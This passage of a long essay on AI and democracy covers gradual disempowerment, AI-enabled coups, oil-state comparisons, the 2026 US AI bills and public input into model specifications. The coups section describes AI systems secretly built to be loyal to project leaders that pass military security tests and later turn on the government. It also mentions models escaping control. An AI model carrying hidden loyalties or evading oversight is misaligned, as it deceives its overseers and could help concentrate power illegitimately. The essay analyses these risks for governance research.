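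A more convincing test would use a real agency and a rule it has already finalized. Researchers could mix AI-written comments into the original ones at several volumes, ask staff to process each version with their usual tools, and compare the summaries. If an important objection from a small union disappeared at ten times the normal volume, the agency would know before it received that many comments in a real case. For benefits, researchers could insert wrong decisions whose cause they know, and measure how many a claimant, an appeals officer and an auditor can find and correct. Robodebt would have failed such a test within weeks if someone had had the authority to run it and publish the result.

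Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want governments to set thresholds in advance, much as AI companies do for dangerous capabilities. For example, a court that moved from using AI for internal research to using it for bail recommendations would automatically have to tell defendants, keep full records, and have a judge approve each decision. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) find that existing oversight relies on separate compliance offices and occasional approvals, whereas AI agents need continuous supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues conclude in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that existing tests are inadequate too. Thresholds would also need to depend on what a decision can do to a person, however simple the software, because a threshold that applied only to advanced AI would not have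 stopped Robodebt.

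## Concentration of power as a concern of both fields

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended because ministers obeyed a court, and its victims got a full inquiry because the government lost an election and left office. Political scientists have long studied why powerful people accept such limits. Since 2025, some AI safety researchers have asked whether rulers would still accept them if AI did the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

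Tom Davidson is one of these researchers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host of the AXRP podcast says that Davidson's work had focused on how fast AI might take off and, more recently, on coups. They first discuss how people stage a coup without AI, which political scientists have studied for decades.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control without any AI system rebelling. They use "alignment" for societies as well as for AI, meaning how far an economy, a culture or a state gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

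1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
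5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to affect what happens to them, and perhaps even the means to survive.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

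States depend on people too. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It cannot treat them too brutally, because its soldiers and police are drawn from them and may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues take this argument partly from political science, citing Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who needed money and recruits for war had to bargain with their subjects, and Margaret Levi, who showed how much tax collection relies on willing payers.

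A government might replace these people because its rivals are doing so, or because AI systems can work all night and do not take bribes. The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay a basic income to everyone who has lost a job, could make matters worse. People could still buy food, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

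### Coups with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry about a faster and more deliberate seizure of power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways in which it would make coups easier:

- **Built-in loyalty.** A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
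- **Hidden loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves. An army might then buy robots that pass its security tests and later turn on the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to gain power until they are strong enough to take the rest.

A shorter version, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to power: a military coup, a private force that a group builds, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

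Solving alignment would not prevent someone from using AI to seize power, and might even help them, since they would need AI that follows orders reliably. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, but in a constitutional crisis that would leave the companies to decide which orders are lawful.

Others have reached similar conclusions by studying democracy. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* draws on research into how democracies arise to suggest that ordinary people have had unusual leverage since industrialisation because they could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. A commenter asked whether the writer had heard of gradual disempowerment.

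### The comparison with oil states

Several of these arguments rely on research on rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea for the Arab world in the 1980s. Such a government can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less power to get one.

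Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that these countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980, after governments had taken over oil production from foreign companies.

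If Andersen and Ross are right that oil money strengthened rulers once it went straight to them, it matters a great deal who receives the income. Profits from AI go mostly to private companies, so a government that lived on taxing them would depend on a handful of firms rather than on its citizens. Unlike an oil field, a firm can move abroad or switch off a service, and it could threaten the government with either.

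The closest precedent may be the Gulf monarchies' labour force. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, with no vote and little prospect of getting one. Citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Their position resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but are no longer in control.

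The comparison is weaker as a forecast for established democracies. Norway had competitive elections and a capable civil service before it found oil in 1969, and it kept them. Researchers have better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it brings down democracies. But the comparison may understate the danger in another way, because even the richest oil monarch needs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and AI might replace those people.

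### Soldiers who refuse to obey

History supports the idea that refusal matters. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

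Soldiers who refuse orders can stop a crackdown only if enough others join them. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors removed him, other officers took the army in, and soldiers killed large numbers of civilians. An automated force would make it even harder for refusal to spread, because whoever controls the software could change every unit at once.

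Political scientists would also question whether soldiers refuse out of conscience. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that officers mostly try to guess which side the others will join, because they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won. Soldiers who behave like this are an unreliable defence of democracy. Human soldiers have carried out every military coup so far. An AI force that reliably refused to fire on a parliament could be safer than an army of frightened conscripts, provided outsiders could check what it would do.

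A force of autonomous weapons would still need people for some time. The forum post on democracy points out that such weapons require supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Surveillance already needs fewer people. The post cites a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Surveillance can help a ruler identify people who are likely to refuse an order and dismiss them before giving it.

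### Elected leaders who dismantle democracy

Coups now end democracies less often than they used to. Since the end of the Cold War, elected leaders have more often weakened democracy while in office, by filling courts with supporters, changing election rules and harassing the press. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this executive aggrandisement. Hugo Chávez did it in Venezuela, and Viktor Orbán did much of it in Hungary after 2010.

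The coup report and political science complement each other here. A leader who wants to control tax inspectors, prosecutors and judges has to find thousands of people who are both loyal and competent, and those people can leak, resign or change sides. Capable AI would end the shortage of loyal, competent staff. It could also search every official's messages for signs of disloyalty, which today's models can probably do well enough.

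This route to power doesn't require the superhuman AI that the report focuses on. Elected leaders have taken over without any AI, mainly because enough voters let them. In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates. Only a small share abandoned their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position. Checks on software would do little about voters who stay loyal. They would help most where a leader has lost public support and needs officials to keep cooperating anyway.

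### Why losers accept elections

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. He explains that the losers usually accept the result because they expect to do better by trying again than by fighting. This requires that they have a fair chance next time, that life in opposition is bearable, and that a rebellion would probably fail or do them too much harm.

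AI could upset losing parties' willingness to accept defeat, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose holding power is worth 100 to a party, being in opposition 40 and losing a rebellion 0, and that fighting subtracts 10 whoever wins. A party with an even chance of winning the next election can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 if it accepts defeat. If a rebellion has a 40% chance of success, the party can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting.

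| Who has lost the election | Value of accepting | Value of fighting | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party in a normal democracy | 70 | 30 | Accept |
| A government whose automated army gives it a 90% chance of winning a fight | 70 | 80 | Fight |
| A persecuted opposition with a 5% chance next time, facing an army that may split | 14.5 | 30 | Fight |
| The same opposition, facing an automated army that leaves it a 5% chance | 14.5 | −5 | Accept |

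In the last two rows, persecution has lowered the value of opposition from 40 to 10. The country in the bottom row would be peaceful and might keep holding elections, but only because the opposition could not win a fight. It resembles the democratic "façade" that Jackson and Woolley expect if wealth and power keep concentrating.

Przeworski anticipated part of this concern in a 1999 essay, where he suggested that an election works partly as a count of who would be on each side in a war. He added that the count becomes less informative once fighting depends on professionals and technology rather than on numbers of people. By that reasoning, votes became a much weaker indicator of military strength once armies had tanks, yet democracies survived, so something else must also sustain them.

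Wealth may help protect democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. People who are well off lose less when they lose an election and would lose more in a civil war. AI might protect democracy if it made everybody richer, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not convincingly rebut this as long as the wealth is widely shared. The finding would be much less reassuring if the wealth went to a few owners.

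### If AI never replaces most people

These concerns all assume that AI can replace most human workers, or at least most soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, objects that both take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and much of people's work to become supervising AI. Henry Farrell also doubts that change will be rapid.

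Even 95% automation might leave some workers with more leverage than they have today. If an automated port cannot run its cranes without 40 technicians, those technicians can close the port. But democracy needs leverage to be widespread, and the technicians may bargain only for themselves. Partial automation could therefore harm democracy without making everyone powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If the model is right, rising wages in the next few years would be little evidence that the gains will last, which makes their theory hard to test early. They suggest measures that would help, such as tracking AI's share of national income separately from that of labour and capital, and counting how many major company decisions AI makes.

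The objection is weaker against the coup argument. Full-scale gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people across most of the economy, while a coup requires it to replace perhaps a few thousand people in key positions. A country could automate the forces that guard its leader even while unemployment is low.

### How safety measures can centralise power

Most of the AI safety field puts loss of control first, and researchers who fear it tend to favour fewer developers, secrecy about dangerous methods, and a government able to stop a training run. Each of these measures gives somebody more power. Davidson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: sharing frontier systems with several parties, buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and auditing models for secret loyalties.

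This conflict already arises in practice. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Keeping such a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but it also gives a few people exclusive access to the world's most capable AI, which is the third danger in the coup report.

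Some measures reduce both dangers. An outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model can look for signs that it might escape control or that it serves one executive. Good security keeps out thieves and makes it harder for an insider to tamper with the model's training. The hard choices are how many people may use a dangerous model and who may forbid its development.

### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

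These choices reached American politics in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in September, and in late November he outlined a law to bring it about in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). The law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control of the overall pace of progress.

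According to VandeHei and Allen, the speed limit would mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could gain authority to block training or releases. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lotz also quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, which explains why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

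Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Fear of concentrated power is thus a reason both to give the American government more control over AI companies and to avoid slowing those companies down too much.

Three bills were before Congress or in draft by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

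| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Release | Commerce Secretary can block it | Needs approval in advance | Government can block dangerous models |
| Limits on pace | Yes | No | No |
| Backers | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democrat | Democrat |

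The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much computing power and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, in July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Amodei now also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees about frontier AI but would let Congress override the states on matters such as content labels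 and deepfakes.

### The charge of "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator or set of rules serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

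Small companies would bear that cost only if the law covered them. The original FRONTIER Act set duties according to a developer's size, and one of its sponsors said it covered only a handful of companies. A law of that kind largely avoids the problem Sacks raised. But it leaves a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

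In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that someone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest requires, show that policy has moved away from it towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry worked to bring this about. Sacks has not proved the charge by that standard, since Congress has not passed anything yet, and a rule is not bad just because Anthropic would profit from it.

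There is better evidence of an attempt to weaken regulation. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates protested, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Companies can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by making it expensive for rivals, and safety advocates seem to have noticed the weakening sooner than Sacks did.

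Critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, welcomes Amodei's concern about a commercial race but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning it. In a summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

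AI safety groups and democracy groups have already acted together on this issue. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to the Senate's leaders with Common Cause and Issue One, which campaign for fairer elections and government (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter explains at length why companies cannot police themselves but does not address how to stop a government from abusing its new powers.

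### Checks on the regulator

Suppose a future president dislikes a company because its chatbot describes him unflatteringly or it refuses to help identify protesters. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, finds that the company's new model is too dangerous to release. A competitor with a similar model and better connections gets approval the same week. Every step would look like safety regulation, and because the evaluators' reports are secret for national security reasons, nobody outside could tell whether the decision was honest.

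Democratic theorists would ask what limits whoever holds such power. They would not conclude that the government should have none, since leaving it with a few unelected executives is hardly more democratic. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have considered such limits to some extent. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and would confine the emergency power to serious and immediate dangers.

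Much would depend on what happens after the emergency order. American experience with emergency powers is discouraging. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress originally gave itself the power to end emergencies without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of legislative veto in 1983. If the president objects, Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency.

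The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless Congress renews them by growing majorities, starting with a simple majority and rising to 60%, 70% and 80%. Applied to AI, this would let an official stop a training run within hours and make a politically motivated ban steadily harder to keep. But it would also let a small minority in Congress end the ban on a model that really was dangerous. A court with access to the secret evidence and its own technical advisers might be a better judge of whether a ban should continue.

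As a further check, the people who test a model should not take orders from the official who decides what happens to it, and leading members of the opposition should see the same reports as the president. Companies need a quick way to appeal, and evaluators who find that someone has hidden or invented a danger need legal protection. State laws and lawsuits also help, because no single official in Washington controls them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI law should not protect companies from liability, which would let injured people sue when the regulator will not act.

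The government's own AI needs rules as well. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe restrain companies, but a president who wanted an AI system loyal to himself could order one for the army or the tax service. Davidson and colleagues therefore want principles for the government's use of advanced AI. Legislators could require each system to follow the law over any individual's instructions, and let auditors independent of the president check that it does.

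Przeworski's account suggests judging the result by whether a party would be willing to lose an election and leave these powers to its opponents. The bills' Democratic sponsors already face a version of this test, since any emergency power would go first to President Trump's Commerce Secretary. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues reasonably call its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But if Congress passed the bill in 2027, most of its powers would begin between mid-2028 and mid-2029, around the next presidential election, so the legislators who wrote the limits would not know which party would soon hold those powers.

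## Public participation in deciding how AI models behave

The bills before Congress concern dangerous models. But even a model that passes every safety test must respond somehow when a user asks what it thinks about abortion, and citizens disagree about the right response. Aligning a model with what people intend does not settle whose intentions count. Staff at a few companies currently make most of these decisions. Since 2023, some of those companies have also asked members of the public how models should behave, often using methods that political scientists developed, but none has bound itself to follow the answers.

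### Why alignment needs a voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose five people must decide how a chatbot answers a question about abortion. It could decline to take a side (A), present the best arguments for both sides (B), or report what most people in the user's country think (C). Three people rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

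One way to decide is to compare the options two at a time. Another is to give each person's first choice 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice 0.

| Option | Two at a time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| B | Loses to A by 3 to 2, beats C by 5 to 0 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| C | Loses to both | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

A is the first choice of a majority, but B wins on points. Supporters of A can correctly say that most people want it, while supporters of B can correctly say that two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

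B wins the points count only because C is on the list, though C is nobody's first choice. If someone removes C, A beats B by 3 to 2 under either rule, so whoever draws up the list has some power over the result. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions: it ranks one option above another when everyone does, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result.

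The usual way of training chatbots on human preferences involves the same choice. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers X to Y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))). The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The formula treats all comparisons as if they came from one somewhat inconsistent person.

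If the five people are the raters and each compares every pair equally often, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C every time. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures. The best fit ranks B first and predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this kind of training in effect carries out a points count. A company that trains a model this way has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. If the company showed its raters A and B far more often than the other pairs, A could win instead.

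Some companies train models on written principles as well as ratings, and somebody has to choose those principles. Researchers can use social choice theory to expose such choices, but not to determine who should get a vote, who should write the list of options, or whether the company has to respect the outcome.

### Experiments in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's programme Democratic Inputs to AI, which began in May 2023, offered ten grants of $100,000 for trial versions of a democratic process that could set rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded. Henry Farrell quotes the call for proposals at length in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. In the call, OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, and whether its default persona should reflect the median person in the world or in the user's country. OpenAI defined a democratic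 process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides. It also said that the results would not bind the company, at least for now.

Andrew Konya and colleagues had groups of Americans develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. The team used software to find points on which different kinds of people agreed, and GPT-4 to turn those points into clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a vote. The guidelines won 75% to 81% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group the team checked, including supporters of each party. The team reported that the process could handle more than 1,500 people in two weeks for around $10,000.

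Sara Fish and colleagues used a proportional rule to represent, in five statements, the views of 100 people on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Any 20 people who shared a view had a claim to one of the statements. In a new sample of 100 people, 93 felt that the list represented them mostly or perfectly. A rule like this would give the minority in the five-person example a statement of its own. But a chatbot often needs a single default, and that would still have to be chosen.

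The clearest result inside OpenAI was a new team, Collective Alignment, which the company announced in January 2024 to continue the work.

#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further by working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to train a model on what the public said. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the project, starts from a "growing consensus" that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should act and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups.

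Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote and favours statements that have high support in every group. Roughly, it multiplies the groups' levels of support. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and another 20%. A statement that 90% of the large group and 40% of the small group accept has 80% support overall, but scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group accepts scores 0.42 and ranks higher. The rule protects minorities, but it sometimes ranks a less popular statement above a more popular one.

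The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the successful statements as instructions for training. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and users found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test that covered nine social characteristics, such as disability and age.

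Anthropic had no obligation to use the result, but it later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the training of the models it sells. This change is small, but it is the clearest case so far of a public process altering a commercial model.

#### Meta's Community Forums

Meta used the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin had developed decades earlier. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University to bring 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States into small online discussions of AI chatbots. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked with the help of an automated moderator, questioned experts, and rated a list of proposals before and after. Among other results, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are dealing with a machine.

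A deliberative poll produces average ratings rather than a decision. Meta said the forums would inform its work, but it is hard to trace any particular rule or product to them.

#### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate, and described it in *Science* in 2024. Across all their experiments, 5,734 people in Britain took part. The system works in five steps:

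1. About five people each write down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The participants criticise the winning draft, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

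The fourth step uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that always selects the option that beats every other option in a two-way vote, if there is one. In the five-person example, it would choose A, while ordinary preference training would choose B.

Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The mediators were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the system would outperform an experienced mediator. The researchers also ran the system with about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population. No government or company had promised to act on the results, and no model's behaviour changed. The experiment tested whether AI can help people deliberate, but not whether people can govern AI.

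### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

In February 2025 OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input into the rules in its Model Spec, and mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It published the results of its next attempt that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

Again, about 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

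This figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI probably counted pairs of answers, in which case choosing at random would have produced agreement half the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model that applied the Spec had learned from human preferences during training, which probably raised the agreement. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where a company most needs to know what the public thinks.

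OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI did not ask the participants afterwards whether either method had captured their views.

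OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes suggested by the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had some good reasons to overrule it. For example, someone judging a single political message will not be thinking about what happens when a campaign sends out a million of them. But the process wasn't democratic by OpenAI's own 2023 definition, because the participants neither discussed the questions with each other nor decided anything.

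According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular sources of ideas, along with problems staff find in testing and the needs of new products.

#### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, which comes first, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits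 set by both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI then asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. None of these accounts mentions a vote, survey or citizens' panel that influenced the five values.

Few people would object to the values, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The political choices are in the details. Under the old Spec, the duty to control an agent's side effects was at the highest level, which users cannot override. The new one moves it to a level they can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though an AI model he consulted thought it made no practical difference. Side effects often fall on people who aren't using the system and had no say in the change, such as the owner of a file that an agent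 deletes.

#### Anthropic's consultations

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing it in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) as a detailed description of the company's own "vision for Claude's values and behavior". Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write it but was speaking personally, defends publication as a form of accountability in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). He argues that it lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes, criticise what they dislike and choose another company's AI. He also notes that the constitution covers Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily all its models.

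Since the 2023 experiment, Anthropic has consulted many people in other ways. In March it published interviews with nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, which its *Societal Impacts* page calls the largest study of its kind. In May, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reported the company's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The interviews reached about eighty times as many people as the 2023 experiment, but only Claude users who chose to respond, and Anthropic chose whom to invite to the dialogues. Unlike the 2023 experiment, neither project asked a representative group to draft or vote on principles. By 2026 both companies were consulting more people than before, but the public's role in writing the rules had, if anything, shrunk.

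### Grading a public process

A company can call almost any consultation democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for checking such claims, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much power a company, agency or other authority has handed over. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

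| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs | The company asks for recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The process writes finished rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the rules if they are feasible |
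| L4 | Starts automatically | A fixed event, such as the release of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment only "arguably" at L1, because the company reworked the statements before using them. If the company had set the criteria for accepting and rewriting statements in advance, the experiment could have reached L2. They also place Meta's Community Forums at L1, and OpenAI's 2025 survey belongs there too. The October 2026 Spec seems to fall between L0 and L1, since the company asked for comments on something it had already decided.

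The level does not measure how good a process is. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a second assessment, which covers, among other things, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether manipulation could distort the result, whether the company can bind itself, and whether outsiders are watching. They warn against moving up the scale with a poor process, because a company could then be stuck with a bad decision.

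An organisation can also earn a high grade on a trivial subject. It might reach L4 on its chatbot's tone of voice and stay at L0 on when to release a dangerous model. The framework accounts for this by grading each kind of decision separately, but an organisation may quote only its best grade in a press release. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify a public process. The rule on side effects seems to meet the first two conditions and, as agents become more capable, probably the third.

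### Democracy without politics

Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han think that most of this work rests on the wrong idea of democracy. In a joint essay, they observe that people who work on AI and democracy rely heavily on deliberation and on sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lottery. A mini-public combines the two: it is a group chosen by lottery to deliberate. Farrell and Han deny that a mini-public can serve as a model for democracy as a whole, though they do not dismiss such groups.

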